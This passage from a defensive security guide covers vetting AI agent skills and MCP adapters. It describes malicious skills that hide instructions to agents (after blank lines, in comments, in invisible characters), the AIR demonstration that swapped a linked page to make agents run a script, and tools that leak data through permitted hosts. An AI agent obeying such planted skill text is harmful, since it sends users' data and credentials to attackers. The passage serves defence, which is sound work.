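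The rule fails if installation runs any of the package's code, as it did with the TanStack malware, so the installer should unpack the files without running any bundled scripts. A disabled skill's contents also have to stay out of the model's context, including its name and description, which hosts normally load at start-up.

### What scanners find

The first three checks cover the origin and components of a release. A scanner looks for harmful behaviour in the adapter's own code and text. In a malicious skill, the harmful part is often the text. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, analysed 35,878 submitted skills and classed 6,637 as malicious. Of the malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code, according to VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). They contained harmful plain-language instructions to the agent, which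 a scanner that examines only code would miss.

The malicious share of 18.5% is a poor guide to the share in marketplaces, because people are more likely to submit a file that they already suspect. According to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*, the security company ESET classed about 25,000 of about 900,000 skills as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious, or about one in 300. That is close to the one in 375 that *MalSkills* confirmed.

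VirusTotal found that in most of the malicious skills, a person reading the files could see the harmful instruction, even if its author had made it look routine. Only 90 skills (1.4%) hid it from human readers. In 56 it came after a long run of blank lines, in 28 it was in a comment that web pages don't display, and in six it involved invisible characters. VirusTotal counts only the cases its software recognised, so the true number may be higher. One of the 90, a skill for sending sales emails, contained an instruction after 672 blank lines to send a blind copy of every message to an outside address. postmark-mcp did the same thing in code.

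These tricks are easy to check for. VirusTotal recommends reading the raw file instead of the formatted page, including the very end. Before scanning, the company should also remove invisible characters and shorten long runs of blank lines. It should do this on a working copy so that the original's signature stays valid.

Other harmful behaviour is harder to separate from normal use. Some malicious skills contain instructions to work silently or to write to the agent's memory files, where an instruction can outlast the skill. VirusTotal gives no count of these because legitimate skills contain similar phrases, and simple rules couldn't reliably distinguish them.

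### NVIDIA's pipeline

NVIDIA puts each skill through a program called SkillEvaluator before signing it. The program has three tiers:

1. It checks the skill's format, licence and text, including for personal data and unsafe characters, and runs a security scanner called SkillSpector. This tier can reject a skill outright.
2. It compares the skill with those already in the catalogue, so that NVIDIA doesn't publish the same ability twice.
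3. Agents carry out a set of tasks in a sandbox, with and without the skill. The difference in their scores is the skill's measured contribution.

Security pipelines do not usually include a check like the third tier. It is useful because, as NVIDIA notes, a skill can pass every security check and still make an agent worse. A company could run a similar comparison on versions 2.4.0 and 2.4.1, which might also reveal a change in behaviour missing from the release notes.

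Staff run SkillEvaluator on the skill's complete folder, but SkillSpector skips the folders for artifacts and evaluation files. The signature covers everything, so a signed skill can contain files that SkillSpector never examined. Customers should therefore run their own scan on the whole folder. NVIDIA's description doesn't include detection or false-alarm rates for the scanner.

### False alarms and missed attacks

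According to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026), researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology disguised known malicious skills and got most of them past every scanner they tried. They also built a tool that runs a skill in a sandbox and tracks sensitive data. It caught 87% of real malicious skills and 97% of attacks in an artificial test set, where its false-alarm rate was about 2%.

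Because very few skills are malicious, even a 2% false alarm rate can mean that most flagged skills are honest. Suppose one in 300 of a marketplace's 30,000 skills is malicious, or 100 in total. The tool would catch 87 of these, miss 13 and raise about 598 false alarms, if the 2% rate held for real skills. Only about one flagged skill in eight would be malicious, so the policy holds a flagged release for a person to read instead of refusing it automatically. This review is much more manageable for one company, which would expect about one false alarm for every 50 honest releases it scanned.

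Scanners that report risky features flag far more skills than are confirmed malicious. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports a scan of 3,984 skills that confirmed 76 as malicious and found at least one critical issue in 534. The other findings aren't all false alarms, because a skill that isn't malicious can still have a serious flaw. But rejecting every skill with a critical finding would exclude about one in seven of those scanned.

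The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes how ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, screens skills. ClawHub looks up each skill's digest in VirusTotal's database and uploads the skill for analysis if it finds no match. It approves benign skills automatically, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily. A company should be stricter about suspicious skills, because a user who wants one can easily click past a warning.

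A clean scan is weak evidence, even when several scanners agree. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports on TrojanPony, a campaign that the security firm AIR says it traced to 487 public code repositories by 26 November. The attackers copied well-known skills, added words such as "improved" to them and included a password stealer. One infected skill was still in a public directory with a pass from three automated security services. Checking the publisher would have been more useful here than scanning, because the copies did not come from the original authors.

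### The AIR demonstration

In June 2026, AIR showed how an attacker could change what a skill does without changing any of its files. The Hacker News (2026) and Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, describe the steps:

1. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which built web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. It told the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a link.
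2. The link led to stitch-design.ai, a domain that AIR controlled. Google's tool is at stitch.withgoogle.com. At first, visitors to AIR's domain got Google's genuine documentation.
3. AIR submitted the skill to a collection on GitHub that had about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. Every scanner that AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe.
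4. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
5. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page told the agent to download and run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed either claim, and AIR was promoting its own skill marketplace when it published them. There is stronger evidence for the method. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found malicious skills that directed Mac users through public text-sharing sites, which let the attackers update the payload without changing the published skill.

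The scanners' results were correct for the files they examined. Hoppe, who traced the skill through its GitHub record, found no malicious line in it. Only the address it gave was wrong, and the file was still online in September. He points out that its instructions to consult the latest documentation and spare the user the installation details would be good practice in an honest skill.

A signature would not have helped, because it covers only the bytes in the package, and the harmful text was on a web page outside it. The folder stayed the same, so its signature would have remained valid, its digest would still have matched the lockfile, and a daily scan of the package would have returned the same clean result.

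The reviewer should therefore list every outside address in a skill and confirm that each belongs to the organisation it claims to. This check would have exposed stitch-design.ai. A genuine site can also change or be hacked, so it is safer to save a copy of the page in the skill's folder before scanning and signing, and point the agent to the copy. Somebody then has to update the copy when the software changes, which is a real burden for a new tool like Stitch.

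### Sandboxes and network allowlists

The company also needs a control that works after the review, such as a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files, programs and network connections a process can use. The sandbox's network allowlist lets the process contact only the hosts on the list. If the email adapter may contact only the mail provider, code that tries to send stolen files directly to an attacker's server will fail.

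A skill that only supplies instructions has no process of its own to restrict, so the limits have to apply to the agent. An agent that could reach only approved hosts could not have opened AIR's replacement page, whatever instructions the skill contained. The list of approved hosts has to stay narrow, because anyone can put a file on a public text-sharing or storage site.

An allowlist wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp. The server sent its hidden copies through Postmark, the same service that it needed for legitimate mail.

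### Signed tools that leak through permitted hosts

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of leak. One of its examples is a tool that uses an outside service to extract text from scanned documents. The tool receives a salary sheet in one call and keeps a copy in memory. When the agent later asks it to process an invoice, the tool adds the salary sheet to its request to the service. The signature is valid, the service is on the allowlist and the agent gets the correct text of the invoice.

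The researchers built five MCP servers, for documents, databases, web access, code checking and mail, and wrote 52 signed updates with hidden code. Every update did its advertised job. They put a random marker in each confidential item and recorded a leak when a marker reached a recipient that wasn't allowed to have that item. They ran 51 attacks three times each, which gave 153 runs for each kind of protection:

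| Protection | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Signature and a stored publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, plus labels on the tool's replies | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, plus a sandbox and network allowlist | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, plus a new process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| An isolated copy for each call, holding all the call's data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Isolated copies that hold only what each destination may see | 0 |

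Tools leaked confidential data in 108 of the 114 runs, and in the other six only the agent did. The second row adds labels to data, such as "HR" or "finance", and a policy uses them to determine where the data may go next. The labels made little difference alone because they control what the agent does with a tool's reply but don't stop the tool from contacting an outside host directly. Adding the sandbox more than halved the number of leaks.

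In a second experiment, the researchers used a language model to write 91 more malicious versions of a note-reading tool. An allowlist stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's host, but none of the 20 that used a permitted host. MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's open-source sandbox for MCP tool calls, gave similar results. It blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted host whenever its network controls were on, but the tool that saved data for a later request leaked in every trial.

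Checks before installation did poorly against the 52 updates. A static scan, which reads code without running it, flagged only one after the researchers obscured the code. A short trial run with decoy data flagged 28 but missed many of the updates that waited for a particular moment or document before acting.

### How data-isolated execution works

The defence in the last row of the table, which Aun and colleagues call germline execution, doesn't try to recognise malicious code. It keeps confidential data away from any code that could send it to the wrong place. The company labels its data and sets a clearance for each destination. An item x may go to a destination d only if

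labels(x) ⊆ clearance(d)

which means that the destination's clearance includes every label on the item. An invoice labelled "finance" may go to a text-recognition service cleared for finance, and a salary sheet labelled "HR" may not. The steps are as follows:

1. Start clean. The host verifies the signature and starts the release in a process that loads the code but never receives user data.
2. Sort the recipients. For each call, the host takes the agent and the destinations declared in the signed manifest, and groups them by which of the call's items each may see. The clearances come from the company, so a dishonest publisher can't widen them.
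3. Check the clean process. The host confirms that it has no second thread, unexpected open channel or shared memory through which copies could pass data to one another. A release that fails this check doesn't run.
4. Make the copies. The host creates one temporary copy of the process for each group, beginning with the group that may see least. The copy receives only that group's items. For any other item it gets the name and no contents.
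5. Control the requests. A copy has no network access. It hands each request to a broker, a separate program that sends the request only if this copy serves that destination. The broker blocks all undeclared hosts.
6. Compare. If a copy with more data tries to contact the same destination, the broker doesn't send its request but compares it with the one already sent. A difference suggests that hidden code tried to add something, so the broker records it for investigation.
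7. Discard. The host ends each copy before it starts the next. If the tool needs to remember something, such as a session token, the broker stores it with the labels of the data that the copy had seen, and gives it only to later copies that may see such data.

Suppose one call involves both the invoice and the salary sheet. The first copy gets the invoice and sends it to the text-recognition service. The second gets both documents and returns its result to the agent, but can't send anything to the service. If hidden code adds the salary sheet to the second copy's request, the service never receives it and the broker detects the difference.

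The delay is small enough that nobody would notice it in an adapter that sends 20 messages a day. A call that needs one copy takes 10 to 49 milliseconds, and starting a new process for every call is 2 to 28 times slower. A call that needed three copies took 97 milliseconds. On four official MCP servers with unmodified code, the median time per call rose from 1.2–18.4 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds. Complete agent tasks took a median of 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 seconds under the other protections.

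The zero in the table needs more caution because the researchers wrote the attacks, the servers and the defence themselves, and their test could detect only markers it knew how to decode. The better argument for the method is their mathematical proof that a request can't depend on data its destination isn't allowed to see. The proof assumes that the operating system, the broker and the company's labels are all correct, and it doesn't cover signals sent through timing.

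Labelling is probably the main obstacle in practice, because few companies reliably label every email and document. The prototype also works only with Python servers on Linux, and a tool that keeps its state in memory loses it between calls. A remote server can't run in copies at all, so the host has to assume that each reply may contain anything the server was ever allowed to access, which also blocks some legitimate uses.

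### Permissions to enforce at run time

A company can adopt the main lesson without the full method. A declared permission helps only if something outside the extension enforces it, since malicious code will ignore its own manifest. For the email adapter, these limits would cover the attacks described so far:

| Permission | Setting for the adapter | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The mail provider's host only, with no automatic redirects | Transfers to an attacker's server |
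| Recipients | Only the addresses in the agent's call | Hidden copies like those of postmark-mcp |
| Data | Only the message and attachments for this call | Theft of other files |
| Memory between calls | None, or a small store outside the adapter | Data saved from one message and added to another |
| Programs | No starting other programs or installing packages | Downloaded malware |
| The agent's memory and settings files | No changes without the user's approval | Instructions that outlast the extension |
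| Deletion and other irreversible actions | A person approves each one | Harmful commands that leak nothing |

The rule on redirects comes from a test by Aun and colleagues in which a permitted host redirected a request to an attacker's host. A broker that followed the redirect sent confidential data to the attacker's host, and a broker that refused sent nothing.

An ordinary allowlist can't enforce the limit on recipients, because the forbidden address is inside a request to a permitted host. The adapter has to send its requests to a gateway, which compares the recipients with those in the agent's original call before contacting the mail provider. The gateway can also hold the mail account's credential, so the adapter never needs access to it.

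The last row of the table is necessary because data isolation protects only confidentiality. A request to delete a mailbox may contain no confidential data, so the broker would allow it. Requiring approval for every action would soon lead people to approve without reading, so the company should require approval only for actions it can't undo.

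## Keeping long-lived secrets out of adapters

The email adapter needs a credential to send mail from the account. If a bad release steals a copy, that copy can still work after the adapter is removed. The danger is greatest with a long-lived secret, such as a password or API key that works until someone changes it. The company can keep the credential in a separate program, give the adapter one that expires within minutes, or do both.

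### How adapters get their credentials

A local adapter usually receives its key when the host starts it. The host reads the key from a configuration file and passes it in the start-up command or as an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives to a new process. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) encourages it by telling local servers to take their credentials from the environment. Other adapters save a token in a file after the user logs in once through a browser.

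None of these methods separates the adapter's own code from its libraries. The invented library examplefold only splits header lines, but it runs in the same process as the rest of the adapter and can read every environment variable with one line of code. It can usually also open the user's files and find keys for other services there. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, call this "ambient authority", meaning that installed code gets everything the host process can access, without separate approval for each credential.

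One machine often holds many keys. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a healthcare technology company with nine agents, where one agent's shell start-up file contained 12 API keys. On another agent's machine, every account could read the file that held all of that agent's credentials. GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked secrets, analysed what an npm worm called Shai-Hulud 2 had collected from 6,943 machines, 59% of them build machines (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). It found that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets. Each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine on average, so deleting the adapter's configuration file may leave seven copies behind.

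### Surveys of servers and skills

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found candidates through two search engines for internet-connected systems and contacted each one, confirming 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used static tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal customer records. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found OAuth even less often, with 380 of 414 servers lacking it. The two studies probably differ because they chose their servers differently.

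Both studies measured how a host logs in to a server. For the email adapter, how the server logs in to the mail provider matters more. Skverer (2025) studied this for the security company Astrix in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, using a language model to classify the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories. About 30% of the repositories were not real servers. Of the rest, 88% needed credentials, 53% used static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Among servers with API keys, 79% took them from environment variables.

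These percentages are rough. The model read the documentation, not the code, and couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers. The sample favoured popular repositories, and Astrix sells a product that addresses the problem. The survey dates from October 2025, before the latest protocol changes.

During 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files in public GitHub repositories, and 2,117 of them worked when the company tested them. The count doesn't show what share of adapters leak, but it shows how easily a key in a configuration file becomes public. GitGuardian partly blames official set-up guides that tell users to write the key into the file. Owners are also slow to cancel leaked keys. In January 2026, 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian had found working in 2022 still worked.

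Chen and colleagues sampled 17,022 skills, a random 10% of the SkillsMP marketplace as of 12 February 2026. They searched the text and code for credentials, ran 3,156 suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake keys, and reviewed the results by hand. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills (3.1%), of which 437 were careless rather than malicious. In the careless skills, 73.5% of the problems came from code that printed sensitive values, usually left over from debugging. Printing a key in an ordinary program might only put it in a log, but agent hosts feed a program's output to the model, so the key enters the model's context and anyone who can steer the model can ask for it.

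Models are poor at guarding secrets. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested how often agents give away credentials in response to phishing messages. When the agents were told to log in, leak rates ranged from 19.9% to 76.7%, depending on the model. Without that instruction, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but its rate of refusing legitimate requests rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. A model that refuses most legitimate logins isn't much use, so it is better to keep secrets away from both the model and the adapter.

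### A broker that adds the credential

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the mail account's key. The adapter sends the broker a request without a credential, and the broker adds the key and forwards the request to the mail provider. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a detailed design. Applied to the email adapter, it works like this:

1. Register. The adapter connects to the broker, which asks the operating system which process is calling. The adapter can't simply claim to be another program.
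2. Ask for a permission. The adapter names the credential it needs and the limits it will accept, such as POST requests to one address at the mail provider, with a body in a set format.
3. Decide. The broker compares this with the company's policy and grants the permission, refuses it or asks for further approval. If it agrees, it returns a handle, which works only in this session.
4. Send. The adapter submits the message with the handle, a sequence number, a random value and the time. The broker uses these to reject repeated requests.
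5. Check. The broker checks the method, host, path, size, headers and body format. It rejects any login header that the adapter has added.
6. Add the key. Only now does the broker insert the credential and contact the mail provider.
7. Return the answer. The broker removes any credential from the reply, passes the rest to the adapter and records the request in a log.

The adapter has to let the company change the address it sends requests to. The broker also has to run under a different account or in a different container, because an adapter with the same rights could read the broker's files. Jin and colleagues assume that the operating system keeps the processes apart and that the attacker doesn't have administrator rights.

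Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. Their test program ran in a sandbox and made an authenticated request to GitHub without having the key. They looked for the key in the program's environment variables, its outgoing headers and 12 common file locations, and did not find it. They also sent requests to three other websites that return whatever they receive. No login header came back, so the broker had not attached the key to those requests. All 16 checks gave the expected result.

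That is a useful demonstration, but 16 checks by the product's maker can't show how well the product would resist a determined attacker. For example, Kenney and colleagues didn't test redirects to an attacker's host.

### What the MCP rules require

With a remote adapter, two logins are involved: the host logs in to the MCP server, and the server logs in to the mail provider. The protocol's current rules, from its revision of 28 July 2026, are mainly about keeping the credentials for these two logins separate. Authorization is optional in MCP, but a remote server that supports it should follow these steps:

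1. The host calls the server without a token. The server refuses and tells the host which authorization server issues its tokens.
2. The host opens a browser, and the user approves the access. The host's request must include the MCP server's address in a field called "resource".
3. The authorization server issues a token for that MCP server, which is the token's audience.
4. The host sends the token in a header with every request. It must not put the token in the web address, where logs often record it.
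5. The MCP server checks that the token names it as the audience, and rejects any other token.
6. To reach the mail provider, the MCP server uses a separate token from the provider's own authorization server. It must not pass on the token it received from the host.

Suppose a malicious calendar server receives a token from one of the company's agents and tries it on the email server. The email server has to reject the token because the token's audience is the calendar server. Without this check, a malicious server could use its customers' tokens at every service that accepted them.

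Step 6 forbids token passthrough, which Model Context Protocol bans for several reasons. Passing a token through can bypass limits that a service applies to particular clients. The mail provider may also log a request as coming from the host when the MCP server sent it. And a thief with a stolen token could use the server as a relay for taking data. Some developers have had to change existing software to comply with the ban. *ADR-005*, a design record for an MCP server that connects to the file-sharing software Nextcloud, removes passthrough entirely and replaces it with audience checks and an optional token exchange.

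These rules have two gaps. First, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that tying a token to one audience works only if the authorization server supports it. The host must send the "resource" field either way, so its presence doesn't prove that the token has a limited audience. Second, a malicious server can ignore the rules that apply to it. The audience check still protects the other services, but the malicious server keeps any token it has for the mail provider.

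Using OAuth doesn't guarantee that a server is secure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. In 96.6% of the servers, they found a flaw in dynamic client registration, which lets a new program register itself without anyone's approval. An attacker could, for instance, register a program with their own return address and trick a user into approving it. The server would then send the login code to the attacker. The researchers could test only these 119 servers from start to finish, so the percentages may not hold for the rest. The July revision discourages this kind of registration and keeps it only for older systems.

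A company can also decide centrally who may use which MCP server, instead of leaving that to individual users. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets the company do this through its identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. For 2,000 agents, this is much easier to control than 2,000 separate browser approvals.

### Exchanging one token for another

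The separate token that the rules require can come from a token exchange, in which a program presents one token and receives another with a different audience and narrower permissions. For the email adapter, it would work as follows:

1. The host calls the adapter with a token that is valid only for the adapter.
2. The adapter checks the token and sends it to the authorization server. It asks for a token for the mail provider, with permission to send mail and nothing else.
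3. The authorization server confirms that the user has access to the mailbox and that the adapter may act for that user.
4. It issues a token that works for 15 minutes and only at the mail provider.
5. The adapter sends the message. When the token expires, it has to ask again.

The permission is called a scope in OAuth. If the scope is limited to sending, a thief who steals the token can't read the mailbox. An adapter that also reads mail should get a separate token for reading, and only when a task needs it.

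The mail provider has to trust the authorization server that performs the exchange. Many companies will find that their provider trusts only its own server. In that case, the broker can log in to the provider through ordinary OAuth and keep the refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program uses to get new short-lived ones. The adapter should never receive the refresh token, since anyone who copied it could still get new tokens after the adapter was removed.

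With a local adapter, the host or broker has to exchange the long-lived key for short-lived tokens. It can't deliver new tokens through environment variables, because other processes can't change an adapter's environment variables once it has started. The adapter has to fetch each token from the broker or let the broker add it to the request. The second option is safer because the adapter sees neither the long-lived key nor the short-lived token.

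### Workload identity in place of a stored key

The program that asks for a token has to prove which program it is. If it does so with a stored password, the company has only moved the long-lived secret to another place. Workload identity avoids this by having the platform that runs the program vouch for it, as a build service does for a workflow in trusted publishing:

1. An administrator registers the broker's workload with the authorization server and states what it may access.
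2. The cloud platform starts the broker and gives it a signed statement of its identity, which expires soon afterwards.
3. The broker presents the statement to the authorization server.
4. The authorization server checks the platform's signature and the registration, and issues a short-lived token for the mail provider.

With an identity issued by the platform, nobody has to store a key or remember to replace it. But the platform identifies only the machine or container, and can't distinguish the adapter's own code from its libraries. If the adapter had this identity, the examplefold library could also request a token. The company should therefore give the identity to the broker and run the adapter elsewhere.

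On many cloud machines, programs get these credentials from a metadata service at the fixed address 169.254.169.254. The Model Context Protocol documentation warns that a malicious server can send a host to this address instead of a genuine authorization server during login, and may learn the machine's credentials from the host's error messages. The company should block adapters from reaching the address, and hosts should refuse to follow links to it. In the test by Kenney and colleagues, requests from the sandbox to Amazon's and Google's cloud metadata services timed out.

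Workload identity suits agents that run in a cloud or data centre. It is harder to use on an employee's laptop, where usually no platform can verify the identity of each program separately.

### A 15-minute token and a one-year key

Suppose version 2.4.1 of the adapter sends an attacker the credentials of all 2,000 agents, and each credential can read the agent's mailbox. As before, the agents handle 40,000 messages a day in total. The company removes the adapter after eight days but doesn't cancel any credentials. For each credential, the time that remains to the attacker is

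time left after removal = lifetime − age at removal

and the number of new messages at risk is that time multiplied by 40,000 a day.

| | 15-minute token | One-year key |
|---|---|---|
| New messages at risk during the eight days | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| Longest time the credential works after removal | 15 minutes | 365 days |
| New messages at risk after removal, at most | About 417 | 14.6 million |

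A typical credential is halfway through its life when the company removes the adapter, which halves both figures in the last row, but the one-year key would still expose 35,040 times as many new messages as the token. The difference almost disappears if the company cancels the keys on the day it removes the adapter. But GitGuardian's figures on old leaks suggest that many owners don't cancel leaked keys, and a company that hasn't noticed the theft has no reason to.

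The calculation covers only new messages. Fifteen minutes may be long enough to copy much of a mailbox, including mail from years ago, so a short token lifetime protects future mail far better than stored mail. To protect stored mail, the company has to limit what the token can read and how quickly. The table also assumes that the attacker didn't get a refresh token. If the attacker did, the second column could look much like the third.

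### What a running adapter can still do

The first row of the table is the same for both credentials because an adapter that is still installed keeps getting new tokens. Each agent's adapter would receive one every 15 minutes, or 768 over eight days, and could send each one to the attacker. It could also use a token immediately, as the attacker's code did at TanStack with a build service's short-lived identity token.

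With a broker, the adapter has no token to leak, but it can still send harmful requests through the broker. If postmark-mcp had used a broker, its request to Postmark would still have contained the hidden recipient, and the broker would have added the key and sent it. A body format without a BCC field would have blocked that request, but the attacker could then have put the address among the ordinary recipients. The gateway therefore still has to compare the recipients with those in the agent's call.

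Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats with and without a broker, on a scale where 25 is the worst. With a broker, the rating for a user pasting a key into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The rating for a credential with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a broker doesn't change what a key allows. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement of their company's product, but the order seems right. A broker prevents theft of the key much better than it prevents misuse of the access.

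The broker gives the company one place to stop that misuse. If the broker refuses all requests from version 2.4.1, every agent's adapter loses access to mail at once, even on machines that nobody has cleaned up yet.

### The costs

A broker that holds the keys to 2,000 mailboxes is a much more attractive target than any single adapter. Smithery, a popular service that hosts MCP servers, shows how bad a failure can be. GitGuardian's researchers found that a flaw in how it built servers exposed a token with far too many permissions. Anyone with the token could run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the API keys of thousands of customers. A company can limit such damage by running several brokers. With 20 of them, each serving 100 agents, a break-in at one would expose 100 mailboxes, provided the brokers don't share an administrator's password. Jin and colleagues also suggest running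 the broker's sensitive parts in protected hardware.

Creating a short-lived credential for each action adds little delay to email. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured a broker that works this way. Excluding an earlier approval step, it added 28.2 milliseconds to changes in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, and 136.9 milliseconds to changes in Amazon's cloud. Even at the higher figure, an agent that sent 20 messages a day would lose less than three seconds a day. The delay would matter much more for an adapter that made thousands of small database queries.

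Availability is a bigger concern. If the broker or authorization server fails, every agent that depends on it loses access to mail within 15 minutes, whereas an adapter with its own key would keep working. An offline laptop can't get new tokens, but it can't send mail either, so the adapter can save messages and send them later. Long tasks need access after the user has left, and the Agentic AI Foundation says the July revision explains how hosts can request refresh tokens for this. The company shouldn't solve the problem by issuing tokens that last for days.

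Someone also has to configure the broker correctly. In one of the tests by Kenney and colleagues, the broker put the key in a header, but the service expected it in the web address, so the request failed. No key leaked, but the adapter would have been useless until someone corrected the setting. *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) reports that managing OAuth tokens on hosted servers added so much complexity that the developers ran the servers on users' own machines instead. Running them locally was simpler, but doing the same with a third-party adapter would bring its code closer to the user's files.

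### When a service accepts only a static key

Trail of Bits points out that many services don't support OAuth, so some adapters will need a long-lived key for years to come. The company can still reduce the risk:

- Create a separate key for this adapter, ideally one for each group of agents, with the fewest permissions the provider offers. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing.
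- Keep the key in the broker, which can add a static key to a request as easily as a token.
- If the provider allows it, make the key work only from the broker's network address. A stolen copy is then useless elsewhere.
- Replace the key on a schedule. With a new key every 30 days, the most new messages at risk after removal would fall from 14.6 million to 1.2 million.
- Keep keys out of prompts, command lines and logs, and scan configuration files before anyone uploads them to a repository.
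- Record which agents depend on each key, so that staff can replace it quickly after an incident.

Some adapters can't work through a broker, for instance because they have the provider's address built in. The company can at least keep their keys out of configuration files. Astrix's free MCP Secret Wrapper fetches the key from a vault, a secure store for secrets, and starts the server with the key in an environment variable. This removes one copy from the disk and makes the key easier to replace. It doesn't protect the key from the adapter, which can still read the variable.

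If the provider offers only a key with full control of the account, and the adapter must hold that key itself, the company should treat this as a reason to refuse the adapter. An approver who admits it anyway should assume that any bad release will take the key.

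## Releasing in stages and watching the first installations

Adapter 2.4.1 may pass all six admission checks and still contain something harmful. The company can limit the damage in two ways. With a cooldown, it waits a fixed time after publication before installing the new version, so that scanners, researchers and other customers can find a fault first. With a canary release, it gives the new version to a few of its own agents and watches them for faults. A cooldown puts none of the company's agents at risk, but it works only if somebody outside is looking. A canary can reveal faults that appear only with the company's own mail and models, at some risk to the agents that go first. It makes sense to run the cooldown first and then the canary.

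### How long malicious releases stay online

Renovate, a program that proposes updates to a project's libraries, has offered a waiting period since 2019, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026). The original reason was stability, because npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, which can break the software of anyone who has already adopted it. William Woodruff made the security case in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (November 2025). In eight of the ten attacks he examined, the attacker had less than a week before being stopped, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

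Santos-Grueiro tested the idea on the 41 malicious releases he reconstructed for his study of release evidence. They stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them. A three-day cooldown would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day one, because those 40 were all removed within 2.5 days. The remaining release has no known removal time. Only 17 of the removal times are exact, but another 20 are upper limits, so some releases may have been removed sooner.

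The results are less favourable in his larger set of 4,229 malicious npm versions, where 76% had a public advisory within one day, 83% within seven and 90% within 30. Advisories often appear after the registry has removed a release, so these figures probably understate how many a cooldown would stop. Both sets include only discovered attacks.

The 41 releases also came mostly from well-known packages, which get much more attention than a small email adapter does. The malicious version of postmark-mcp may have stayed on npm for up to eight days, so a seven-day cooldown could have ended while it was still available. The company should treat seven days as a minimum for an extension with few users.

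GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* warns that waiting to install new releases does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. But waiting can help even against a compromised build if somebody notices it quickly. An outside researcher reported the malicious TanStack packages about half an hour after the first upload, so a one-day cooldown would probably have kept them out.

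### Cooldown settings

Over sixteen weeks in the middle of 2026, cooldowns appeared in more package tools than any other new feature, according to *package manager trends* (2026). The defaults still differ widely:

| Tool | Waiting period | Default |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm 11 | 1 day | On |
| npm | Chosen by the user | Off |
| Dependabot, GitHub's update program | 3 days | On, except for security updates |
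| Renovate | 3 days for npm packages | On in its "best practices" configuration |
| Snyk's automatic upgrades | 21 days | On, and users can't change it |
| Cargo, for Rust | Chosen by the user | Off, available from Rust 1.100 |
| VS Code extensions | 2 hours | On for automatic updates |

pnpm introduced its default with version 11 in April 2026. npm has had the option since February, but blog.stephane-robert.info points out that users have to turn it on. The Rust setting is also optional, as Gooding (2026), in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo*, reports.

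pnpm's default is weaker than it looks. If no version old enough fits the request, pnpm installs a newer one anyway. Since version 11.1.3, a waiting period that the user sets explicitly is strict, and pnpm then refuses anything younger. Santos-Grueiro's figure of 36 releases assumes the strict form, so he advises users to set the value explicitly, even if it is the same one day.

A small configuration mistake can turn off a cooldown without warning. Tanaka and colleagues found a repository whose owner had written "default: 4" instead of "default-days: 4", which delayed nothing. A cooldown can also fail because it counts from the wrong date. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot counts from the date of the commit behind a tag, so a release from yesterday passes a seven-day check if its commit is 100 days old. This matters for skills and MCP bundles because publishers often distribute them through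 GitHub. The company can avoid the problem by counting from when its own catalogue first records the release's digest.

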